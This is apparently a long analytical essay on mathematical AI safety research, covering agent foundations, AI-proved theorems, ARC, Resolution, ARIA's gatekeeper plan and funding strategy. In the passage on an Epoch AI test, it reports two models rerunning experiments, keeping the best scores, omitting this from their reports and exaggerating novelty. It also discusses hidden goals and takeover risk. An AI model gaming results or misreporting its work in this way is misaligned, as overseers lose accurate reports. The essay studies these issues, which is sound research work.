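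In a 1936 paper, Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can decide, for every statement of logic, whether it is provable. This settled a question that David Hilbert had made famous. "Computer" then usually meant a person who did calculations, and Turing based his proof on an analysis of what such a person does with pencil and paper, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to fixed rules. An electronic computer first ran a program from its own memory in 1948.

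Defenders can therefore fairly claim that a theory of great practical importance came twelve years before the machines. But Turing was studying something that already existed. Offices were full of people following rules, and Charles Babbage had designed a general-purpose mechanical computer a century earlier.

Turing also had two ways to tell that the work was succeeding. Hilbert's question was precise enough that mathematicians could recognise an answer. And Alonzo Church had reached the same answer a few months earlier using a very different definition, which Turing then proved equivalent to his own. When different definitions lead to the same concept, it is probably the right one, and mathematicians can see this without an experiment. Agent foundations has no question as precise as Hilbert's, and its researchers have not converged on a definition of an agent. The ten properties that followed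 from logical induction are perhaps the closest it has come to such signs of success.

Turing's work is also only one famous success, and nobody has counted the similar efforts that failed. The critic suspects that computation is unusually easy to formalise. Altair's other examples are weaker, because cosmologists have many measurements of the universe even though they cannot rerun it, and nuclear physicists built a series of test piles before the first reactor.

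### Contact with real models

The most direct attempt so far uses language models as the players in a game between programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models could understand these programs. They showed the models 239 strategies for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time with the strategies' names hidden, and 84% with every name in the code scrambled.

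Copies of one model, Kimi K2, then wrote programs to play against each other, and could rewrite them after seeing their opponents' code. Some copies were told to avoid exploiting others and some to deceive, but the deceivers did not do much better than their opponents. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler and settled on versions of tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move. They examined the opponent's code most in the first game and much less afterwards.

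This has little bearing on Löb's theorem, because none of the programs had to prove anything. FairBot's achievement is to cooperate in a one-shot game, where tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate interpreters of each other's programs, which is even further from proof. That may be more practical, but a model can misread a program, so FairBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer applies.

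The mathematics has also produced one prediction about ordinary language models. Cole Wyeth, who works on agent foundations, predicted that without extra training they would be fairly good at imitating an ideal predictor that considers every possible program. Wyeth says this seems to be true, but calls the evidence very loose.

Natural latents may be the easiest of these theories to test. An experimenter could create data with a known natural latent, train networks of several designs on it, and check whether every network that predicts well contains the latent. The experimenter would then repeat the test with data in which the latent fails the redundancy condition. If the networks shared the latent equally often in both cases, the theorem would not explain why they share concepts.

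| Test | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement | Not passed | The theories define quantities, such as the error in a natural latent, but researchers have yet to establish a reliable way to measure them in large trained models |
| Advance prediction | Barely tested | Wyeth's prediction is loose, and the games between programs did not test Löbian cooperation |
| Baseline | Not yet applicable | There is no practical tool to compare with a simpler one |
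| Scale | Not yet applicable | Researchers first need a clear result in small trained models |
| Outside use | Not passed | Other theorists extend and check the results, but nobody appears to rely on them for a practical job |
| Safety decision | Not passed | No developer appears to have changed how it trains, tests or releases a model because of these theorems |

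## What changes when AI can do the mathematics?

Mathematicians spent years on the theorems about idealised agents, but AI systems can now settle harder questions in weeks or days. On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had found a counterexample to Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous conjecture about prime numbers. He built it with the company's model Claude in about 41 days, according to Hutchison's *AI, Cryptography and the Urgent Race to Rekey* (2026). In December, djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, compared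 with an earlier record of four in a whole year.

Proofs have also become cheap. In one day in October, OpenAI published results on 372 open problems, after trying about 4,000. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) estimates very roughly that each result cost between $100 and $1,000 in computing.

### How much evidence is a new theorem?

An observer could once learn something from a hard theorem because proving it took so much work. A mathematician with other options had judged the definitions worth a year's effort, and had probably come to understand them well while looking for the proof. When a model finds a proof overnight, no mathematician has made that judgement or gained that understanding from the search.

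Suppose that, without AI, a sound programme had a 50% chance of proving its main conjecture within three years, and an unsound one had a 20% chance. A proof would raise an observer's estimate that the programme is sound from 5% to about 12%. If AI increases those chances to 95% and 90%, the same proof raises the estimate only to 5.3%. The numbers are invented, but any tool that helps sound and unsound programmes alike will make a proof weaker evidence that a programme is sound.

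None of the six tests depends on how many theorems a programme has proved, so easier proofs do not directly change any programme's verdict. The remaining difficulty is in choosing the definitions, finding out whether they describe trained networks, and running experiments that could contradict the theory. Success at these is now much better evidence that a programme is paying off than another proof is.

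In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he knows of no direct practical implications of any of OpenAI's 372 results. One result is a slightly faster method for splitting a signal into its frequencies, which he does not expect anyone to adopt soon. But he has no doubt that mathematicians who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do new things with them, some of practical value. Getting from a theorem to a use can take years, as it did for boosting, which came into wide use 14 years after its first theorem.

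Easy refutations are more useful to a young programme than easy proofs. ARC's researchers spent a person-year on their conjecture about mechanistic estimators before an OpenAI model found a counterexample. A team can now ask AI to attack a conjecture before building anything on it. Finding a counterexample at that stage saves the team a year of work. The team learns little if the model settles nothing, because OpenAI's model made no progress on about nine in ten of the problems it tried.

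### Why proofs might make automation safer

The founders of Resolution are more optimistic. They want AI to do much of alignment research, and think the main difficulty will be telling real progress from apparent progress. Theory offers a second way to do this, besides experiments. They write that "a proof is worth a thousand experiments" and that even an informal proof is worth hundreds.

Attempted proofs could make a large difference as a second filter on ideas, after experiments. Suppose AI agents generate 1,000 ideas, of which ten are good, and an experiment passes 90% of the good ideas and 10% of the bad ones. About nine good ideas and 99 bad ones survive, so only 8% of the survivors are good. If attempted proofs then filter the survivors equally well, and their errors are independent of the experiment's, about eight good ideas and ten bad ones remain. About 45% of these are good, and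 there are few enough for people to examine them all.

Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, told 80,000 Hours that theory is potentially easier to automate than experimental work, because a computer can check a proof. Developers can then reward a model for each correct proof, and models do best on tasks with this kind of reward. Irving also thinks theory can address cases that experiments cannot. A theorist can describe mathematically a system much more capable than any that exists, then ask whether a method of supervision would work on it. Irving says nobody can yet prove that current methods would.

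The founders expect their theories to be simplified ones, so an experiment could always add to the confidence that a formal proof gives. They are not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems doing the research have no hidden goals.

### What a proof checker cannot check

Even with a proof checker such as Lean, people have to check that a theorem's definitions mean what they intended. Levine imagines a tool that returns a correct formal proof of a weaker inequality than the one its user wanted. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of OpenAI's results came with complete Lean proofs. When they wrote, a few days after the release, people had not yet compared the formal statements with the original problems.

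Mathematicians can make that comparison because the original problems are already precise, but nobody has an equally precise statement of what it means for an AI system to be honest. A theorist might define an honest system as one that never asserts a sentence it considers unlikely. Even if a proof checked in Lean showed that a system met this definition, the system could still mislead people by choosing which true sentences to leave out.

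Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) develop this worry into a general argument in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. Two of the four authors, Irving and Jacob Pfau, are also founders of Resolution, so the strongest critics of the plan include people trying to carry it out. Bowkis and colleagues call proving a theorem a "crisp" task because experts agree on whether someone has succeeded. But a developer deciding whether to release a model needs an overall estimate of the chance that it is pursuing a hidden goal, and reaching that estimate involves two judgements that people often get wrong.

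One question is how much a test reveals about behaviour that nobody can safely observe. Developers cannot give a powerful model the chance to cause a catastrophe, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests or smaller models with deliberately planted faults. A second question is how far separate pieces of evidence depend on each other. Suppose ten papers each have a 10% chance of being wrong about a model's safety. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If all ten rely on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, the chance is at least 5%.

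This dependence would also weaken the two filters. If the proof and the experiment use the same mistaken definition of honesty, many bad ideas will pass both. The share of good ideas among those that pass both could then stay much closer to 8% than to 45%.

Bowkis and colleagues accept that human researchers make such errors too, but expect AI agents' errors to be harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Copies of one model share blind spots. Agents may also make mistakes that no reviewer would think to look for. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under examination that it is being tested. In most sciences, later work corrects such errors, but a developer who releases a dangerous model because of one may not get the chance to correct it.

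Some safety arguments may also be too long or too strange for people to follow. The machine-checkable proof of the Riemann hypothesis has 17 million lines, according to Hutchison. Reading it at one line a second without stopping would take more than six months. As supporters of automated theory rightly point out, people need to read only a proof's theorem and definitions and can leave the rest to the checker. This doesn't work for an overall safety assessment, because no program can check whether the assessment's definitions fit a real model or whether it combines the evidence properly.

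Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to tasks that people cannot check. To trust this, developers would have to predict how a network generalises, and the paper lists learning theory as one research direction for doing so. Automating the mathematics would therefore be safer if some of the theory it is supposed to produce already existed.

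### How good is AI at open-ended research?

Several groups measured this in 2026. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a new way of training language models after their initial training. Each had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their inventions with a recent method invented by humans, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes.

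Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after Epoch adjusted for the extra training time that Sol's method needed. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models also reran nearly identical experiments and kept the best scores, despite writing in their records that this would inflate the results. If a useless method's scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of one point, picking the best of ten runs will make the method look about 1.5 points better than it is. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its report, and Sol left them out.

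This partly supports Resolution, since an agent cannot get a false theorem past Lean by submitting it ten times. But both models also exaggerated how new their methods were, and a proof checker does not protect against that. An agent could prove an easy theorem and describe it as important.

Newer models that had probably learned about the human method in training still could not fully match it, so having the right idea was not enough. An earlier study by the Princeton evaluation project CRUX also found problems beyond the engineering. AI agents wrote papers on questions that human researchers had already studied, and those researchers graded the papers. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the papers were rejected.

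AI does better when researchers have already defined the problem and can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can detect. It warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research, which lacks such measures. At the end of November, UK AISI's *Technical primer* reported that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

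These measurements may soon be out of date. Owen and Bye think models are already doing far better than they would have a year earlier, and Irving expects skill at tasks without a clear right answer to lag behind mathematics by less than a few years. But Christiano warns in *Returning to ARC* that conceptual research by AI "may remain 'slop'" even in a crisis. For now, the evidence favours using AI to try to prove or disprove conjectures while people choose the definitions.

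### Automation inside alignment theory

*Returning to ARC* says ARC's researchers already use AI extensively, and that ARC is hiring someone to build better tools, secure access to models and computing, and automate as much of its work as possible. ARC's problem suits automation in one respect, because a computer can score an estimator by comparing its error with that of random sampling. But a computer cannot check whether the estimator is mechanistic, so an AI system rewarded only for accuracy might find a cleverer way to sample, as a human entrant in ARC's contest did.

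Levine's survey instead offers outside mathematicians precise questions from several programmes. Each section ends with at least one open problem, and a public collection, Math for AI Safety (MAIS), gives the full context and invites solutions and new problems. The first problem, MAIS-01, concerns FairBot, the program that cooperates if it can prove its opponent will. Suppose a formal system has a proof, k symbols long, that "if P is provable, then P is true". Löb's theorem guarantees that P has a proof too, and the problem is to determine how long the shortest one might have to be.

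If the length grows only as a modest power of k, two FairBots might be able to complete the search that cooperation requires, but exponential growth could make it impossible in practice. Levine suggests starting with a small experiment that runs the search for two specific programs and records the lowest limit at which they cooperate.

MAIS-01 was open when Levine published the survey in September 2026, and it is the kind of question AI might now answer quickly. How much the answer matters for safety depends on whether real agents will ever reason like FairBot, which AI could not settle as easily. Levine notes that software by Duclaux and colleagues already writes Lean proofs that pairs of programs cooperate. The OpenAI model's counterexample to ARC's conjecture is a clearer case of AI settling a question that alignment researchers had been unable to answer.

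### When an assumption turns out to be false

AI can also refute the assumptions on which other theorems rest. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that, for some fixed δ above zero, every method of solving satisfiability puzzles with three variables per clause takes at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest puzzles with n variables. Computer scientists had relied on it for about 25 years. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The computer scientist Lance Fortnow writes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that it came with a Lean proof and that researchers posted simpler proofs within days. Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026).

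Many theorems have the form "if the hypothesis is true, this other problem is also hard". They are still correct, but they no longer give any reason to think the other problem is hard. It may be hard anyway, and the larger question of whether P equals NP is still open. The practical effect may also be small. For example, a method that took 2^(n/log₂ n) steps would refute the hypothesis but need about 10³⁰ steps for a puzzle with 1,000 variables.

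Arguments in alignment theory rely on unproved assumptions too. The prime-number example of an obfuscated argument works only if factoring large numbers is hard. The October result does not threaten that assumption, because the best known factoring methods already take less than exponential time. A fast factoring method would ruin the example, but it would not show that honest debaters can find the flaw in every false argument. ARC might even benefit if cryptographers turned out to be wrong about scrambling programs, because that would weaken the objection that someone could scramble a network's weights beyond analysis.

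If several theorems depend on the same unproved assumption, refuting it removes the support for all of them at once. A developer who wants to use such theorems in a safety case can list the unproved assumptions behind each one, work out which conclusions would hold without them, and ask the best available AI to try to refute those assumptions before the release.

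## How should funders decide when to start, expand or stop?

In 2025 and 2026, three funders of mathematical safety research made large decisions based on little evidence. One gave $160 million to a single organisation, one divided £27 million among 60 projects, and one cancelled an £18 million competition shortly before applications closed.

### A large grant to one organisation

Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, gave Resolution the $160 million. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base, and the other $52 million depends on hiring success and computing needs. Six weeks passed between the first conversation and the confirmed grant. Resolution's founders came from UK AISI's alignment team and from Timaeus, and aimed to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that Resolution was approaching 30 staff after a couple of months.

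The founders of Resolution admitted that no non-profit theory group had yet affected frontier-scale training, and that all of their own bets could fail. They argue that a large organisation has a better chance because its research areas can fill each other's gaps. For example, singular learning theory might show when to intervene in training, and debate might show which behaviour to aim for. Separate groups that exchange ideas only every six months will get very few exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away. A large organisation can also spread the cost of the security that AI companies may demand before they share their best models.

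The announced conditions on the $52 million concern growth, not research results. Resolution could meet them by hiring well and needing a lot of computing power, even if none of its theories worked. In the funder's defence, a year or two may be too short to judge a theory, and paying for results tempts researchers to exaggerate them. But Resolution also hopes to raise at least ten times its original target of $100–150 million if it can demonstrate success. Its funders would be wise to decide what counts as success before they see the results.

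### Sixty smaller grants

UK AISI launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with money from governments, charities and AI companies. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The organisers shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about one in 13. Grants ranged from £50,000 to £1 million and averaged about £450,000. The funded projects cover economics and cognitive science as well as mathematics.

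UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* sets out five criteria for the initial selection:

- Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the project's research priorities.
- Feasibility: the plan has clear objectives and methods, and a realistic timetable and budget.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the project will produce tangible outputs, and the team can explain how they will reach people who could use them.
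- Capability: the team has the expertise to deliver, and its budget is reasonable.

Shortlisted teams spent four weeks improving their proposals with an expert sponsor. A panel independent of the sponsors then assessed the proposals. Successful teams normally receive funding monthly in arrears, provided they report on agreed milestones.

One funded project shows how a theoretical proposal can be made testable. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict which solution a network will reach. They plan to test the method at a meaningful scale and see whether developers can use it to steer training towards complex, aligned solutions instead of simpler, misaligned ones. If the distribution is wrong, or is right but gives no control, the experiments should show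 this.

The five criteria favour competent teams with useful plans, but none requires a team to say what result would make it abandon its theory. A milestone report can also confirm that a team proved its theorem on time without showing that the theorem describes real networks.

The Alignment Project's future has been uncertain too. In February 2026 the government press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* said a second round would open that summer. By August, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* page said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to offer other academic grants. A team that does well in its first year therefore can't count on a second stage.

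### A cancelled competition

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, started its Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 to develop AI with mathematical safety guarantees. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's founding document, argued that testing was not enough and proposed a guarantee of the form

for every starting condition C in the set I, P(harm given C) ≤ p

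where p is an agreed limit. The set I can be infinite, so nobody could establish this by testing each condition. The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI system that would let another system act only within agreed limits:

1. AI models would help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, such as an electricity grid, and define harm within it.
2. Developers would train a controller for the grid in a way that made its behaviour easier to verify.
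3. An AI model would search for a proof that the controller kept the probability of harm below the limit.
4. A proof checker, which people had itself formally verified, would check the result.

Such a proof is only as good as the model of the world it relies on, so Dalrymple wanted teams of people to audit that model.

Each part of the programme aimed to disprove a specific sceptical claim: that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, that AI meeting such a specification could not compete economically, or that no one would use such AI even if it were competitive. Most research plans are less clear about what success would show.

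The £18 million would have gone to one non-profit to develop the AI for this process. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the agency first funded up to five teams for three and a half months to prepare full proposals. It cancelled the competition in November 2025. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five frontier models had all been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the winning team was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon anyway. Dalrymple already thought ARIA would probably choose no winner, but had not realised stopping was possible until the agency's chief technology officer suggested it.

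ARIA moved the money to tools for writing and checking proofs. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann says the programme also changed course because international agreement to require gatekeepers in time had become less likely. The programme now aims to help AI agents produce software, hardware and control systems with proofs that they work correctly, starting with cybersecurity. Earlier research by the US defence agency DARPA had shown that formally verified software could withstand sustained attacks by testers, even aboard a helicopter, but the proofs took enormous effort. Ammann expects AI to greatly reduce that effort.

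ARIA stopped because it thought the £18 million would buy little that AI companies were not about to supply, although no experiment had refuted the gatekeeper idea. Researchers usually compare a method with the best alternative available today, but a funder also has to consider what will be available when the project ends. The rapid improvement in AI mathematics during 2026 suggests that ARIA's forecast was good. It's less clear that companies will supply the rest of the plan, such as controllers that are easy to verify. The new aim is also different, because secure software would make society harder to attack, including by a misaligned AI, without making that AI aligned.

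### Why not back only the best programme?

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher explained why a scientific community should divide its efforts. If every scientist joins the programme most likely to succeed, the community may neglect a less promising one that deserves a few people. The tenth person on a neglected programme can add more to the community's chance of success than the twentieth on a popular one.

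Suppose a field has 20 researchers and needs only one of two programmes to succeed. The better programme has a 50% chance of success with ten researchers and 55% with all 20. The other has a 20% chance with ten. Dividing the researchers equally gives a 60% chance that at least one programme succeeds, because the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. That is higher than the 55% chance from putting everyone on the better programme.

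Kitcher noticed that ambition can help produce this division. A scientist who wants credit for a discovery may choose the programme that is less likely to succeed because fewer people would share the credit. A funder can produce the same division directly by comparing how much the next grant would add to each programme, rather than asking which programme is best overall.

The example assumes that the programmes succeed or fail independently. If the weaker one could work only if the better one also did, dividing the researchers between them would lower the chance of success from 55% to 50%. A funder therefore has to ask whether several programmes could all fail for the same reason before spreading money across them.

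### Which programme should a funder try first?

In *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (1979), the economist Martin Weitzman imagined a row of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a payoff x. The searcher knows the odds for each box, opens them one at a time, and finally keeps the best payoff found. Weitzman proved that the best strategy uses an index z for each box, which solves

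c = expected value of max(x − z, 0)

A box's index is how large the searcher's best payoff so far would have to be for opening that box to be just barely worthwhile. Under the rule, the searcher opens the box with the highest index first and stops when the best payoff so far is at least as large as every remaining index.

Suppose opening a box costs 1. A long-shot box has a 10% chance of paying 100 and otherwise pays nothing. Its index z satisfies 1 = 0.1 × (100 − z), so z is 90. A safe box always pays 20, so its index satisfies 1 = 20 − z and is 19. The searcher should open the long shot first, even though its average profit is 9 and the safe box's is 19.

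| Strategy | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Open only the long shot | 9.0 |
| Open only the safe box | 19.0 |
| Open the safe box, then the long shot | 26.0 |
| Open the long shot, then the safe box if necessary | 26.1 |

The searcher can risk opening the long shot because the safe box limits the loss if it fails. The order makes hardly any difference here, but leaving out the long shot would lower the expected payoff by about 7. If opening the long shot cost 9 instead of 1, however, its index would drop to 10, and a searcher who already had the safe 20 should leave the long shot closed.

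### Where the search rule fails

Funders can rarely tell right away whether a research programme will pay off. Boosting took 14 years to go from its first theorem to wide use. If a long shot cost 1 unit a year for 15 years, a funder would pay 15 units for a prize worth 10 on average, and so should never start.

An early test can change this. Suppose a test after the first year passes 90% of the programmes that would eventually succeed and 10% of those that would not. About 18% of programmes pass, and half of these will succeed. Continuing one that passes costs another 14 and is worth 50 on average. A funder who stops the programmes that fail the test makes an average profit of 5.5 per programme started, instead of a loss of 5. If the test passes half of the programmes that would not succeed, the profit falls to about 0.4. Dividing a grant into stages is worth little unless the tests between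 them can separate programmes that will succeed from those that won't.

Weitzman's rule also assumes that the payoffs in different boxes are independent. Two long shots that each have a 10% chance of success give a 19% chance of at least one success if they are independent, but only 10% if they always succeed or fail together. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano argues that much current alignment research is correlated in this way. If highly capable models learn to do whatever training rewards, regardless of how developers adjust the details, many such adjustments will fail together. A related reason OpenAI gave for contributing £5.6 million to the Alignment Project is that the field will need "uncorrelated" outside work if current methods do not scale. Theory programmes could also fail together, since all of them would have little effect if developers were too rushed to adopt anything new.

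A fall in the value of AI companies could also reduce the money available to many safety groups at once. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock-market listings. Coefficient Giving is Resolution's only funder so far. A funder that promises money for a later stage can reduce this risk by setting the money aside at the start.

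A deadline may leave no time to open the boxes one after another. If each takes three years to open and the searcher has only four, opening both at once gives an average profit of 26.0, which is almost as good as the ideal order and much better than opening either one alone. A funder with a deadline should often pay for several programmes in parallel, even though some of the spending will turn out to have been unnecessary.

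A funder may not know when the deadline is. Irving told 80,000 Hours that people might still be arguing about timelines a week before someone trains a superintelligent model. This is one reason he does not plan to put all of Resolution's resources into a single bet at the last moment. He also expects diminishing returns from extra computing power in any one research area, and thinks researchers need to know that they will not suddenly lose their jobs. When time is short, he prefers problems that need shallow mathematics, because finding the right definition might take six months or a year, while building a deep theory could take decades.

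Weitzman's searcher keeps only one payoff, but research results can be worth more together, as Resolution expects of learning theory and debate. A failed programme may also reveal an obstacle that others can then avoid. The index therefore undervalues programmes whose results would help others, and a funder has to estimate that benefit separately.

### How much do Christiano's estimates depend on their inputs?

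A simple formula connects Christiano's 10% chance that ARC achieves its main goals with his estimate that its work would cut the risk of an AI takeover from, for example, 20% to 19.6%:

reduction in risk = current risk × chance of success × share removed

The last term is the share of the risk that success would remove and that nobody would have removed without ARC's present work. Christiano gives no figure for it, but it must be about 20% to produce his result, because 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.004, or 0.4 percentage points. It would be slightly lower if some of the benefit came from the smaller ways he expects ARC to help.

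| Assumptions | Current risk | Chance of success | Share removed | Reduction (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's estimates | 20% | 10% | 20% | 0.400 |
| ARC is less likely to succeed | 20% | 2% | 20% | 0.080 |
| Developers seldom use the results | 20% | 10% | 5% | 0.100 |
| Takeover is less likely | 5% | 10% | 20% | 0.100 |
| All three changes | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.005 |

The last estimate is 80 times smaller than Christiano's, and reasonable people could hold either. Nobody has direct evidence about the risk of takeover, and Christiano runs ARC, the organisation whose chances he estimated. A funder could ask several people outside ARC to estimate each input separately before discussing them, which would at least show where they disagree.

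Suppose another safety project could use the same people and money to reduce the risk of takeover by 0.1 percentage points. With Christiano's other figures unchanged, ARC is the better choice if its chance of success is above 2.5%. Disagreement about the overall risk of takeover hardly affects this comparison, because a lower risk would shrink the benefits of both projects. It matters much more to a donor choosing between AI safety and work on malaria.

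A funder can expect to spend less if researchers might recognise early that their programme is failing. Suppose ARC needs three years of funding, has a 90% chance of failing and, if it is failing, has a 60% chance of recognising this within the first year, near the end of Christiano's window of six to twelve months. The funder could then stop after one year in 54% of cases, which would reduce the average cost from three years of funding to about 1.9.

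In the discussion below the essay, Christiano also says that explaining AlgZoo, ARC's collection of tiny trained networks, would be "a huge milestone", and that ARC is prepared to abandon a method that doesn't scale as well as training does. A commenter then described a tool that had supposedly explained several AlgZoo networks, including one with only 432 weights, but kept the code private. A funder should not count such a claim until someone outside the project has reproduced it on networks that its author did not choose.

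### Turning the six tests into stages

Funders can use each of the six tests as a point to decide whether to continue. The table lists what they could ask for at each stage.

| Stage | What to ask for | Who should check | When to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A quantity the team hopes to measure, and a result that would make it give up | A theorist and an experimenter from outside the programme | The team still can't define the quantity precisely by the agreed date |
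| Measurement | Accurate values on small trained models with known answers | An outsider who reruns the code with fixed settings | The values depend on settings that nobody can justify |
| Advance prediction | Dated predictions and their derivations, made before the experiment | A rival group that makes its own forecasts and runs the experiment | The theory predicts no better than its rivals |
| Baseline and scale | Better results than the best simple method at equal cost, on large models the team did not choose | People who favour the simple method and tune it themselves | The advantage disappears and the team can't identify a fixable cause |
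| Outside use | Evidence that other people rely on the method for their own work | The users, after free help from the team has ended | Nobody continues to use it |
| Safety decision | A developer's written statement of which result would change or delay a release | An independent evaluator with access to the model | Developers won't let any result affect their decisions |

The first stage should be cheap, and a few people working for a year may be enough. Later stages need more engineers and computing, so the most informative test should come just before the largest increase in spending. For most theory programmes, that means comparing the method with a simple baseline before paying to apply it to frontier models.

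Teams should also report every attempt at a test, not just the one they passed. A funder can allow a second attempt when the team has found a specific mistake, but should treat a pass on that attempt as weaker evidence.

A funder's response to a failed test should depend on why it failed. If a theory makes wrong predictions even where its assumptions hold, the funder should end the grant. If the method works but needs too much computing to be practical, as Gallager's codes did in 1960, the funder can pay someone to preserve the work until computing is cheaper. If another group is about to supply the same tool, the funder can move the money elsewhere, as ARIA did. If the theory is promising but cannot be ready before the deadline, the choice depends on how confident the funder is about the deadline. A small grant may still be worth making in case AI progress is slower than expected.

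Funders should set the review date in the original agreement. Dalrymple's surprise that ARIA could stop its competition suggests how easily people continue a process just because they have started it. ARIA's newer cybersecurity funding makes stopping easier. Teams work in eight-week cycles, a separate partner attacks each verified system, and ARIA can decline to make any awards in a round. Eight weeks is a sensible interval for testing software but much too short for most theories.

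### Do milestones distort research?

Researchers who need to reach a milestone may choose an easy one, or keep working towards it after they discover a better question. Reporting also takes time, and someone who spends three working days a month on it loses about a seventh of the time available for research. These problems are worst for small teams, and payment in arrears also makes it hard for them to cover salaries until the money arrives.

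ARC's refuted conjecture shows how a badly chosen milestone could do harm. If a funder had promised more money for a proof, ARC would have had a reason not to look for the counterexample. It would be better to offer the same reward for a proof or a counterexample. Likewise, a team that runs a fair experiment and reports that its theory failed should receive enough money to publish the result and find new work.

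Irving wants Resolution to celebrate negative results as much as positive ones. He points out that complexity theorists already do this, since three of the best-known results about whether P equals NP are proofs that particular methods cannot settle the question. A similar result in alignment could help persuade developers to slow down or show researchers which approaches to avoid. But a negative result is useful only if it rules something out, so a report that a problem was difficult should not earn a large new grant.

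Some funders prefer to choose excellent people and leave them alone. This lets researchers follow unexpected ideas and suits the first stage well. It works less well once a programme has dozens of staff, because its leaders then have jobs and reputations to protect. A funder can preserve some freedom by attaching conditions to only part of each grant and letting the team propose new milestones, as long as the team does so before seeing the results.

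### Do large grants take people from other work?

More funding cannot immediately increase the number of experienced researchers. Resolution's founders acknowledge that the shortage of these researchers already limits how much funders can usefully spend, and that their own hiring may make it worse. They offer salaries well above those at most non-profits and universities. They also do not currently plan to hire people who need substantial mentoring, so their growth could leave fewer opportunities for early-career researchers.

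Suppose a grant pays for 40 researchers, and half of them come from other safety groups where they would have been 80% as productive. The 20 who are new to the field add their full value, but the other 20 add only a fifth of theirs, so the field gains the equivalent of 24 researchers instead of 40. The gain could be even smaller if a group loses its leader and can no longer supervise its remaining staff.

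UK AISI's alignment team, which ran the Alignment Project, lost several people to Resolution. The institute is not planning a similar programme in 2026 and has given no public reason, so we can't assume the departures were the cause. But a funder considering a grant of this size should ask which teams will lose people and whether those teams can continue without them.

Recruiting people from outside safety research does much less harm to other safety work. Resolution wants to recruit strong mathematicians, computer scientists and physicists who have not worked on alignment. Irving also thinks many safety researchers at AI companies would have more influence in governments or non-profits, because the companies already employ so many of them. He is hiring, so he has an interest in this being true, but his argument about diminishing returns is the same as Kitcher's.

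Part of Resolution's base grant will go to other researchers and to infrastructure for the whole field. Its founders also want the field to create more posts for younger researchers with their own ideas. A funder could tie large grants to creating such posts, for example by paying for a junior post at another institution whenever a programme recruits an experienced researcher from a smaller safety group.
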